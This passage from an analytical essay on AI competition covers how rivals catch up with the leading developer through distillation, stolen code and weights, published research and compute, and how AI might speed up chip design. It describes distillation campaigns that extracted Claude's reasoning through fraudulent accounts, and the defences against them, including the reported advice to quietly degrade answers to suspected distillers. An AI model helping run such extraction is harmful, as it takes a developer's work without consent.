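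Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the most detailed account, attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three developers: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. They targeted Claude's reasoning, programming and tool use. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training examples for a reasoning model. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign of more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

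Distillation can start almost as soon as a model is released. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, claims that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Kimi K3 was available by the end of August. If the claim is true, some of Fable 5's abilities reached a rival's released model in under three months.

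The advisory calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and says it makes their development times "significantly shorter", but doesn't say by how much. Its details need some caution, because it lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. China's commerce ministry denied the accusations and replied that American companies had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. In at least one reported case, the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data for its model Inkling with other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

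Epoch AI finds the evidence patchy, but thinks distillation can cut the compute a follower needs for broadly similar abilities several times over. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, and distillation was one of several reasons. The savings are much larger on narrow tests. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a series of smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems, against 97% for R1, and 62% on graduate-level science questions, against 72% for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science.

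A distilled model may therefore look closer to the leader on popular benchmarks than it is in general use. The leader's answers also aren't enough to build a strong reasoning model. The model still has to practise on its own, so its developer needs practice problems, experience and chips. Epoch concludes that a company with a tenth of the leader's compute can use distillation to shrink its disadvantage severalfold, but probably not to eliminate it. Since the leader's answers are never better than the leader's model, the follower also needs ideas of its own to get ahead. Epoch doubts that companies short of compute find such ideas faster. Scarcity gives them a reason to take risks on unusual methods, but Google and OpenAI, with far more compute, developed the Transformer-based language model, the rules for scaling it and the reasoning model.

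Leading developers have begun to defend against distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods reduced the data that distillers collect from Claude by about 90 to 99%. The company mainly protected the model's reasoning and made it harder to probe Claude repeatedly through networks of resellers, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

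Even a cut of that size might leave enough data. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude, if its 10 million exchanges averaged about 10,000 tokens. A 90% cut would have left it with 10 billion, and a 99% cut with 1 billion. Followers can also use other companies' models or buy records of legitimate customers' conversations with Claude. Tom's Hardware describes buying such records as much harder to stop.

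The defences will test how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. If it is as important as the agencies claim, Chinese models should fall further behind from late 2026, especially in the skills their developers had been copying from Claude. If the lag stays about the same, either the developers found other sources or they depended on distillation less than their accusers believe.

### Stolen code and stolen models

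A follower that steals the leader's code and research notes learns everything a departing employee could tell it, and more, but it still has to train a model. If it steals the weights, it can skip training and run the leader's model as soon as it has set up enough chips.

Situational Awareness expected American companies' algorithmic secrets to be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger within a few years, and said the companies' security was so poor that China could easily steal those secrets. Companies may have improved their security since 2024. But theft would matter more once AI does the research. According to the essay, a country that stole an automated AI researcher could use it to start its own intelligence explosion, and might get through it before the leader if it was less cautious.

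The table summarises the channels. The delays for staff, talk and theft are estimates without a dated case behind them.

| Channel | What the follower gets | Time until its own model has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The full method | Over 7 months for AlphaFold 2's details, plus training; much less for ideas that open developers publish at once |
| Staff moves | The method and a knowledge of failures | Several months to a year |
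| Talk | Usually the outline of a method | 1 to 6 months |
| A released product | Proof that something is possible | 4 to 7 months for AlphaFold 2 and o1 |
| Distillation | Many of a model's skills, but not the method | Under 3 months for Kimi K3, if the American agencies are right |
| Stolen code | The full method | 1 to 4 months, mostly for training |
| Stolen weights | The model itself | Days to weeks |

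### How much cheaper it is to follow

All these channels help followers reach a given level of capability with less compute than the leader needed. One way to measure this advantage is by how quickly the compute needed for that level falls after a developer first reaches it. The blog post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* calls this catch-up progress and estimates it for models released between 2023 and 2025.

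The analysis takes a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's combined index. For each score, it finds the first model to reach it and every later model that did so with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed. The reductions ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score. Their median was 16-fold, and an average weighted towards the scores with better data was about 60-fold, so the compute needed halved every two to three months. The final estimate, which also takes other evidence into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

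One pair of models shows the same thing. Alibaba released a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 about seven and a half months after a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The newer model used roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better on the tests. If efficiency improves 60-fold a year, a tenfold saving should take about seven months.

One reader objected that the results depend too much on a few models whose developers had used an unusual amount of compute. The author reran the analysis without two of them, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, and the weighted average fell only from about 57-fold to 44-fold. The reader's other objections are harder to answer. Developers have had more time to tune newer models to the benchmarks, and newer models often do more computation for each answer, which the analysis doesn't count. Still, the two disagree much less than their exchange suggests. The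 reader expected that matching DeepSeek-V3.2 a year later would take about 13 times less compute, and the author expected 20 times less.

Catch-up progress differs from frontier progress, which is how far new methods would push the best model on a given amount of compute. One reason is that the first developer to reach a level often wastes compute. Grok 3 was the first model in the analysis to score 45, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band with much less compute, by the available estimates. The world's algorithms had not improved that much in a week. Followers can also distil from a model that has already reached the level, which the leader could not do. They also know the level is attainable, so they don't have to look for signs that it isn't.

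Confusing the two would greatly inflate the estimates of r. A 20-fold gain in a year is 4.3 doublings. Dividing that by the 1.2 yearly doublings of OpenAI's staff would give an r of 3.6, whereas Ho and Whitfill got 1.3 using the growth of ordinary training efficiency. The higher figure includes what followers gain from the leader's work, which a leader improving itself can't count on.

For a follower, though, catch-up progress is the right measure. The table shows how different rates would affect a company with less compute than the leader.

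| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Saving after 4 months | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (an older estimate, for the main phase of training only) | 1.4-fold | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 2.5-fold | 10 months |
| 20-fold | 2.7-fold | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 3.9-fold | 7 months |

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together. If Chinese developers have a tenfold compute disadvantage, their average lag of seven months would best fit the highest rate of catch-up progress, and it would be hard to explain if that rate were only threefold a year. The comparison is loose, because the compute used for individual models may differ by less than yearly budgets do.

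### When AI does the research

Several of the channels depend on people. Hyperdimensional predicts that the automation of AI research will happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". AI agents don't change employers or discuss work with friends at other companies. If they make most of the discoveries, the human staff may know only part of what their company has found and would have less to pass on. What they did know would also go out of date sooner. A researcher who left after three months of very fast progress might take methods that the company had already replaced.

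The leader would also have more reason to keep its best models to itself. It could sell access to a model that can do AI research, but it might gain more by using the model for its own research, especially when it has too few chips to do both. If the leader doesn't release the model, rivals can't distil from it or even see what it can do.

AI would help followers too. Much of the work of copying an idea is trying variants until one matches what the leader has shown to be possible, and an agent can do this day and night. Prime Intellect's contest, in which the best agent closed most of the gap to a human record, resembles this kind of reconstruction. But the agents may already have read about some of the ideas, which they couldn't do with a secret one. A follower short of chips would also still be slow, because rebuilding an idea takes experiments.

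A follower might not have to copy the leader's ideas if it can rent the AI models that do the leader's research. Suppose the leader uses its seventh model to build an eighth, then sells access to the eighth. A follower can use the eighth to build a ninth without having paid for the research behind the eighth. On this fast-follower argument, self-improvement gives the leader no lasting advantage, because its rivals can also buy access to each improved model.

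Followers already do this to some extent. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code for its own software development. This may also be harder to stop than distillation, because a programmer working on a training program looks like any other programmer. A distiller sends tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill, a pattern that Anthropic says reveals the distillation.

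But the argument depends on the leader selling its best model promptly. If it uses the eighth model internally for three months first, the follower's rented researchers are always three months behind the leader's own. The leader can also refuse to serve a competitor, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI's employees. Or it could secretly give worse answers to a competitor it suspected of using its model for AI research. The American agencies recommend that companies treat suspected distillers this way, by sending them to a weaker model without telling them or by deliberately altering the answers, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

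Competition among the leaders makes it harder for any of them to withhold its best model. If OpenAI keeps its best model internal while Anthropic sells one nearly as good, followers can buy from Anthropic, and OpenAI loses the revenue. So the fast-follower argument is strongest while two or more developers are close together at the front. It is a reason to think that a small lead won't grow, but gives little reason to expect followers to catch a leader that has already pulled away.

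Renting researchers also doesn't provide the chips they need for experiments. If research is compute-bound, renting them would therefore help a follower with little hardware much less.

### The same delay at ten times the pace

A follower that receives ideas late would fall much further behind if progress were ten times as fast as today. With software doubling every four and a half months, a follower that depended on copying and received every idea six months late would be behind by a factor of 2.5. If software doubled ten times as fast, the same six months would cover more than 13 doublings, and the follower would be behind by a factor of about 10,000 unless the leader reached a ceiling first. To stay within a factor of 2.5, the follower would need to receive each idea within about 18 days.

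Some parts of the delay would shrink as progress sped up. A leader moving at such a pace must have shortened its training runs or learned to do without them, and a follower that knows how can do the same. But the time before the follower learns of an idea would not necessarily shrink, because it depends on how long the leader keeps its ideas secret and its models private.

Suppose a six-month delay consists of two months of secrecy, one month to rebuild the idea and three months of training. If the follower's work also becomes ten times as fast, rebuilding and training take only 12 days, but the two months of secrecy remain. In the resulting 2.4 months, the leader's software would double more than five times and get about 40 times better. That is far less than 10,000 times, but most of the follower's remaining disadvantage would come from the leader's decision to keep the idea secret. A follower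 that hadn't yet automated its research would do worse, since it would still be rebuilding and training at the old pace.

These estimates of the delay rest on a handful of cases, and those for automated research are mostly judgement:

| Estimate | In 2026 | Once AI does nearly all the research | Basis for the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 months | 2 weeks | The leader sells its best model at once, and followers use it to rebuild the leader's methods |
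| Central | 6 months | 3 months | The leader keeps new models and methods to itself for two months or more, and followers need a few weeks after that |
| High | 12 months | 12 months or more | The leader never releases its best model, and followers have to rediscover its methods |

The central estimate for 2026 is based on the four to six and a half months that rivals took to follow o1, with some allowance for the time OpenAI had the method before anyone else knew of it. The low estimate would apply to a method that leaks early and works on an existing model, as reasoning may have done at Anthropic. After automation, the high estimate has no firm upper limit, because a leader that neither sold its best model nor had it stolen could keep an idea to itself until someone else came up with it independently.

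## Compare the computing power each developer holds

A follower that quickly learns all of the leader's ideas still needs chips to use them. In compute-bound research, the developer with the most chips also finds the most ideas. Scarce compute can therefore stop a developer from pulling far ahead through cleverness alone, but it does not hold back a developer with far more chips than its rivals.

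The research equation gives a rough idea of how far ahead the richer developer could get. In fully compute-bound research, the effort E is simply the compute K that a developer spends on experiments. Suppose two developers learn nothing from each other. The one with more chips improves its software faster at first, but it also runs out of easy ideas sooner. Its advantage stops growing once both developers improve at the same percentage rate:

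K₁^λ / A₁^β = K₂^λ / A₂^β, so A₁/A₂ = (K₁/K₂)^r

With r at 1.2, a developer with twice the compute of a rival eventually has software 2.3 times as good, and one with ten times the compute has software 16 times as good. Larger training runs, which the extra compute also allows, add to its advantage. Copying reduces the gap, and the gap keeps growing only if the ratio of compute keeps growing, so we need to know how unequal the developers' compute is and whether the inequality is growing.

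### The access effect and the performance effect

Better chips and better algorithms both make it cheaper to train a model to a given standard. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They write the performance p that a developer gets for an investment of i dollars as:

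p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is the number of operations the money buys, and f_a is the performance the best algorithms get from those operations. As both functions improve over time, more developers can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer gets more performance for the money it already spends (the performance effect).

Suppose a new skill takes 200 units of compute at today's efficiency, the largest developer has 100 units, a smaller one has 25, and efficiency doubles every year. The largest developer reaches the skill after one year and the smaller one after three. By then, the largest developer's chips can do as much as 800 units can today, and it has moved on to skills that the smaller one doesn't yet have enough compute to reach. So the spread of older skills to smaller developers is not evidence that the leader is losing its advantage.

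In this simple model, the time lead depends only on the ratio of compute and on how long efficiency takes to double:

time lead = doubling time × log₂(compute ratio)

If efficiency doubles every four and a half months, a developer with 1.4 times its rival's compute is about two months ahead. Twice the compute puts it four and a half months ahead, and ten times puts it 15 months ahead. Chinese developers trail by about half that, probably because followers save compute by copying.

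Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant, everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and developers use only models they trained themselves. They then drop these assumptions. Large developers have raised their spending faster than small ones, they increasingly keep their algorithms secret, and some design their own chips, all of which lengthens their lead. Published model weights, stolen models and a ceiling on performance shorten it.

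Even a small lead in performance can be worth a lot in a contest only one side can win, such as trading or litigation. And once the models are equally good, the developer with more chips can still run more copies of its model, or run them faster. Pilz and colleagues mention this as an advantage in defending against attacks, but it would help an attacker just as much.

### Chips in use at the end of 2025

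Developers use many kinds of chips, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). As Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains, it divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number for Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100e. These are the latest estimates Epoch AI has published for individual developers:

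| Developer | Millions of H100e, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | SpaceX |

The figure for OpenAI is fairly reliable. The company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier, and Epoch AI estimated how many chips that would power. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks this estimate against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which gives 1.64 million chips.

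Epoch's figure for Anthropic relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small. Still, Epoch estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana, apparently built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e by then, so a total of over a million is plausible. Cloud bills suggest a larger gap, since OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion in 2025 and Anthropic $6.8 billion, a ratio of 2.4. But that ratio could overstate the gap in computing power, because Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year and it uses many cheaper ones from Amazon and Google.

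Compute only partly explains how models rank. Google DeepMind probably had more chips than Anthropic, yet its best model was five months behind when it came out. Meta had about a million H100e and did no better than DeepSeek. Second Thoughts attributes Meta's result to dysfunction and leadership changes, and says that three of the five companies able to spend billions on a leading model are doing so without success. A developer with a tenth as much compute as the largest holder has a serious handicap, but one with two-thirds as much may still have the leading model if it makes better decisions.

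### Owning chips and renting them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, mainly because it designs its own chips.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of all AI chips sold worldwide. Perhaps 3.4 million were installed and running, and DeepMind used a little under half of those. Google's cloud business used about half the company's AI compute, although some of that ran DeepMind's models for business customers. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, but recommendation systems for posts and advertisements used roughly half of its working chips.

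Owners can therefore enlarge their AI laboratories quickly. If Google had given DeepMind all 3.4 million of its working chips, DeepMind would have had twice as much compute as OpenAI. Google would have had to break contracts with cloud customers, including Anthropic, and degrade the advertising business that pays for the chips. It probably wouldn't do this to gain a few points on a benchmark, but it might if it believed a rival was about to escape.

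A developer that rents computing power may be renting it from a competitor. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that its business could suffer if they cut off its compute or raised the price. Long contracts offer some protection, but Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX offers less because it is largely cancellable at 90 days' notice.

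Rented compute can move quickly between rivals. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone has about 280,000 H100e, almost a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. SpaceX also agreed to rent about the same amount to Google from October.

### Commitments for 2026 and later

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, compared with the about $50 billion OpenAI has planned. He finds that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, while Anthropic's is growing fourfold. If their chip fleets grew at the same rates, OpenAI's fleet would go from about 1.5 times the size of Anthropic's to about 1.1 times within a year.

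OpenAI expects the opposite. In an April 2026 memo, reported in Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, it estimates that Anthropic will have 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW a year later. OpenAI plans to have 30 GW by 2030. If it triples its 1.9 GW in 2026, it will end the year with 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as Anthropic on these figures. But some outside forecasts that Epoch AI cites give each company 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026, which would make them roughly equal.

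Signed contracts also put the two close together. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from a small website that tracks such deals, counts $730 billion for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic. Microsoft is third among the buyers, with $71 billion. (The list says little about Google and Meta, which mostly buy chips of their own.)

These totals are imprecise. Published figures for Anthropic's computing commitments range from $518 billion to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that the higher figure mixes fixed commitments with optional spending, and that the company blacked out its own total in the public filing. Much of the money is also for chips in the 2030s, which can't be used for experiments now.

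### China and the export controls

Epoch's table covers only American developers. For China, we have to rely mostly on the spending comparison, which found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much as MiniMax and Z.ai combined in 2025. Large companies such as Alibaba may have far more compute than these two, so tenfold is a rough estimate of the lead over a Chinese start-up rather than over China as a whole.

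The main cause of China's chip shortage is American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Chinese companies get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. Second Thoughts adds that China makes the shortage worse by barring its companies from using imported chips when a domestic alternative exists, even an inferior one.

Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap between the United States and China has not changed much, and thinks this is why the gap in capabilities has been stable too. It doubts that the compute gap will narrow within two to three years, because American companies are building very large data centres and China cannot quickly increase its production of advanced chips. After that, whether it narrows depends on how strict export controls are, how much smuggling continues and how hard the Chinese government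 pushes to close the gap.

A shortage of chips would matter more once AI does the research. A Chinese developer can copy a model or distil from one, but by Ord's formula, with a tenth of the leader's chips it could run only a tenth as many AI researchers, even with an equally good model. So if the balance of power depended on a Chinese developer matching OpenAI or Anthropic, equal benchmark scores would not be enough.

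### Compute for research

The speed of research depends on the compute a developer sets aside for it. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and R&D, which leaves about 900,000 H100e for R&D at the end of the year.

Anthropic uses a larger share of its compute for research than OpenAI does. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on compute, of which at least 66% went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A year earlier, the share was at least 52%. Applying these two shares to the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 gives 620,000 to 790,000 H100e for research. On that estimate, OpenAI had 1.1 to 1.5 times as much research compute as Anthropic, so its lead in research compute may have been smaller than its lead in total compute.

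Epoch AI says Google's spending on shared AI research suggests that Google DeepMind used around a million H100e for R&D, but this figure is a guess because the budget line also includes philanthropy and legal costs.

### How success buys more chips

A developer with better models earns more, spends the money on more chips, and uses them to make still better models. This loop doesn't require AI to do any research. Second Thoughts argues that it has already helped OpenAI and Anthropic stay ahead for several years, since early success also attracted investors and talented staff.

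Anthropic shows how strong the loop can be. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, while its compute costs rose less than fourfold. In the second quarter it made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Its IPO could raise as much as $100 billion more. Because investors put in money based on the revenue they expect, a developer that has a good year can order far more chips than that year's earnings would buy.

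The loop is slow, though. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. A software explosion that took less than a year would end before chips ordered at its start arrived. During the explosion, a leader could get more compute only by renting chips already installed elsewhere, as Anthropic did from SpaceX, or by diverting chips from serving its own customers. The distribution of chips at the start therefore matters more than orders for later years.

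### What keeps one developer from getting all the chips

Suppliers have good reason to serve several developers, since a cloud company with only one large customer would find it hard to refuse that customer a lower price. Amazon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic total $248 billion, by AIStockWire's count, and Microsoft also sells to both. Investors also back competing developers. Google owns DeepMind and has invested in Anthropic, and the chip company AMD, which supplies Anthropic, has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares. These ties make a second well-funded developer likely, but not a third or a fourth.

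Developers can't always buy the power or buildings they need. *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* (Tangermann) cites reports that roughly half the data centres due to open in the United States had been delayed or cancelled, partly for lack of electrical components. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two companies were looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts while they waited for larger projects. One such site would add less than 2% to the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Delays most hurt the companies with the largest plans, but those companies can also outbid everyone else for whatever space is available.

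World chip production will eventually limit the leaders too. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as world production. Until then, the two leaders could stay level with each other while everyone else fell further behind. A balance of power between two developers is more fragile than one among five.

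The returns to scale also diminish. Each doubling of training compute is associated with about 4.5 more points on the ECI, so a developer with 1.5 times its rival's compute should score about 2.6 points higher. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that lead would take the rival a little over two months to close. To gain another 2.6 points, the developer would need 2.25 times its rival's compute.

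A developer can also order too much computing power. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. About 80% of the $518 billion it expects to spend is due whether or not it uses the chips. If its models fell behind and customers left, it would still owe that money and might have to rent its chips to the new leader.

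### Taking chips from customers

A developer can do more research without any new hardware if it serves fewer customers. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so much of it can presumably be switched between serving customers and running experiments. But cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centres, and Epoch AI points out that the developers may be unable to move those chips to research. Those chips made up about a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025. The table's total for OpenAI excludes them, and including them would raise it by up to about a quarter.

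In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use, according to its accounts.

| Share of paying customers' compute moved to research | Gain in research compute | Revenue lost in six months |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 10% | $4 billion |
| Half | 20% | $8 billion |
| All | 40% | $16 billion |

The revenue column assumes that every unit of serving compute earns the same. A company would first take chips away from serving the customers who pay least, so it would lose less revenue on those chips than the column shows. Even so, giving up nearly $7 of revenue for each extra dollar's worth of research compute makes sense only if the developer can't buy more chips at any reasonable price, or if it thinks a few months of faster research are worth more than its business.

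OpenAI could gain more, because it uses about half its compute to serve users. If it moved all of that to research and Anthropic moved none, OpenAI would have at least 2.2 times Anthropic's research compute, based on the chips each had at the end of 2025. If only Anthropic made the switch, it would have 1.3 times as much as OpenAI. A decision a company could make in a week would therefore change the balance as much as a year or more of building data centres.

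The customers would probably go to a rival, which would use the extra revenue to buy more chips, and they might be slow to come back. Smaller savings in computing power already annoy them. According to Second Thoughts, Anthropic's attempts to free up capacity had accidentally made its programming tool worse at least three times by the second quarter of 2026.

A company with enough cash could bear the losses for a while. The $100 billion that Anthropic may raise would pay for about ten quarters of compute at the third quarter's level, ignoring salaries and the growth in its commitments. No leading developer is known to have made such a switch on a large scale, so estimates of its cost are untested. The benefit is also limited, because with λ at 1, 40% more compute for experiments and AI researchers would make research at most 40% faster. The speedup would be smaller if σ is low and the developer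 cannot use the chips for both.

### A range for the compute ratio

| Estimate | Largest holder's compute divided by the second's | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.1 | Epoch's central estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the contracts OpenAI and Anthropic have signed |
| Central | 1.4 | OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's spending has grown faster since |
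| High | 2 | OpenAI's forecast for the end of 2026, with Anthropic at the low end, or a decision by Google to give DeepMind all its working chips |

The central estimate compares the two developers with the best models. Google DeepMind may have more compute than Anthropic, and perhaps more than OpenAI. Epoch's central estimates for OpenAI and DeepMind differ by 10%, but its ranges are so wide that the actual gap is probably larger, and either developer could be ahead.

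The ratio of research compute could rise above 2 within weeks if one developer stopped serving customers and the other did not. If the follower is a Chinese start-up, a ratio of 10 is a better assumption than any figure in the table.

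## Add the effect of AI-designed chips and shared factories

The ratios above compare chips that developers already use or have ordered. A leader whose AI systems were good at engineering could also design a better chip and keep it to itself. If that chip were twice as fast, the leader would get twice the compute from the same number of chips, so a shortage of compute would limit its experiments less. Chan and colleagues point out that hardware improves more slowly than software, but how much that protects a follower depends on which stages of hardware development AI can shorten.

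### From a design to a working data centre

Engineers first choose an architecture, which sets how many calculating units the chip has, how much memory sits beside them and how data moves between the two. They write the design in code and verify it by simulating the chip on a huge number of test cases. In the layout stage, they decide where each block of circuits goes and how the wires run. A factory then builds the circuits in layers on silicon wafers. Other companies make the memory, and a packaging plant joins it to the processor. Finally, the data centre's owner installs the finished chips, which requires a building and electricity.

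| Stage | Usual time | What AI can shorten in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Several months to over a year | Some of it, though people mostly choose the direction |
| Verification | A year or more, overlapping with the rest of the design | Writing and running tests |
| Layout | Weeks or months for a floorplan | Hours for a floorplan, according to Google |
| Fabrication | 3 to 5 months | Little |
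| Memory | Several months, at the same time as fabrication | Little |
| Packaging and testing | 1 to 2 months | Little |
| Installation | Weeks to a few months | Little |
| Power and buildings | One to several years, if the site is new | Little |

Most of these times are rough norms, and they get longer when suppliers are busy. The whole design process typically takes years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*. This is a venture capital firm's interview with the founders of an AI chip design start-up, who have a reason to stress how slow conventional design is.

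Davidson and colleagues say a factory can begin printing a new design within weeks if the design suits a manufacturing process the factory already runs. Even then, companies usually test a small first batch, because they cannot fix mistakes in silicon with a software update, and a serious mistake requires another production run. If no errors turn up, the first large cluster might be running about six months after the design is finished.

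Suppose designing a chip takes two years and the later stages take six months. If AI cut the design time to one month, the total would fall from 30 months to seven. That is still longer than the current lead, which has a central estimate of four months.

### AlphaChip and its critics

The best-known AI tool for chip design is AlphaChip, which Google researchers introduced in 2020. It treats layout as a game, placing components one at a time on an empty grid and receiving a reward at the end based on the quality of the layout. It trains on blocks from older chips before it works on a new one. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* claims that the program takes hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those that take people weeks or months, and that Google used its layouts in three generations of its AI chips, the TPUs.

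Critics doubt that AlphaChip beats older methods. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised) compared it with human experts, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and gradually stops accepting the ones that make it worse. AlphaChip had done badly in the group's earlier tests, and Google's researchers had objected that the group skipped the practice phase, used too little compute, may have stopped training too soon and tested outdated chip technology.

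For the new tests, Cheng and colleagues started from the pre-trained model that Google had released. They used 256 processes to collect training data instead of 26, trained for twice as long and added designs in 7-nanometre technology, which Google had used for one of its TPUs. Annealing and the human experts still did better with far fewer resources.

This answers most of Google's objections, but it doesn't show how useful AlphaChip was inside Google, because the critics had to use public designs, while Google's engineers can train the program on TPU blocks that outsiders never see. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reported that the dispute resumed in 2024, when Google named the program AlphaChip and critics accused the company of overstating its benefits. As of November 2025, Google had not fully released the data and code behind its original claims.

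The dispute matters less for a race between AI developers. If AlphaChip saves two months on a two-year design, it cuts design time by 8%. If annealing works just as well, any chip designer can save the same amount of time. Even if Google is right, it has published the method, and the chip company MediaTek has already adapted it for its own products.

Google's newer tool, AlphaEvolve, is an agent that proposes changes to programs or circuits, tests them and builds on the ones that work. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in May that its engineers regularly use AlphaEvolve to design the next TPUs. One circuit it proposed, which the company's chief scientist called counterintuitive, went straight into the chip. AlphaEvolve also helped find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache (a small, fast memory) in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. These are the company's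 own claims, and a better circuit may improve only a small part of a chip.

### Agents that design whole processors

In 2026, the start-up Verkor had an AI agent design a whole simple processor. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that the agent started from a 219-word specification and produced a factory-ready layout in 12 hours without human help. The processor would be about as fast as a cheap Intel chip from 2011. It measures 70 by 70 micrometres, and a large AI chip has more than 100,000 times that area.

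In *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), Verkor says this first agent was poor at reasoning about architecture, had trouble understanding timing (whether signals arrive when they should) and needed a very precise specification. Others in the industry pointed out that open-source processors of the same type might have been in the underlying models' training data. Verkor then gave an improved agent the less familiar task of designing an accelerator for a new way of compressing the data a language model keeps in memory while it answers. The agent worked for about 80 hours, and Verkor says it showed judgement about architecture.

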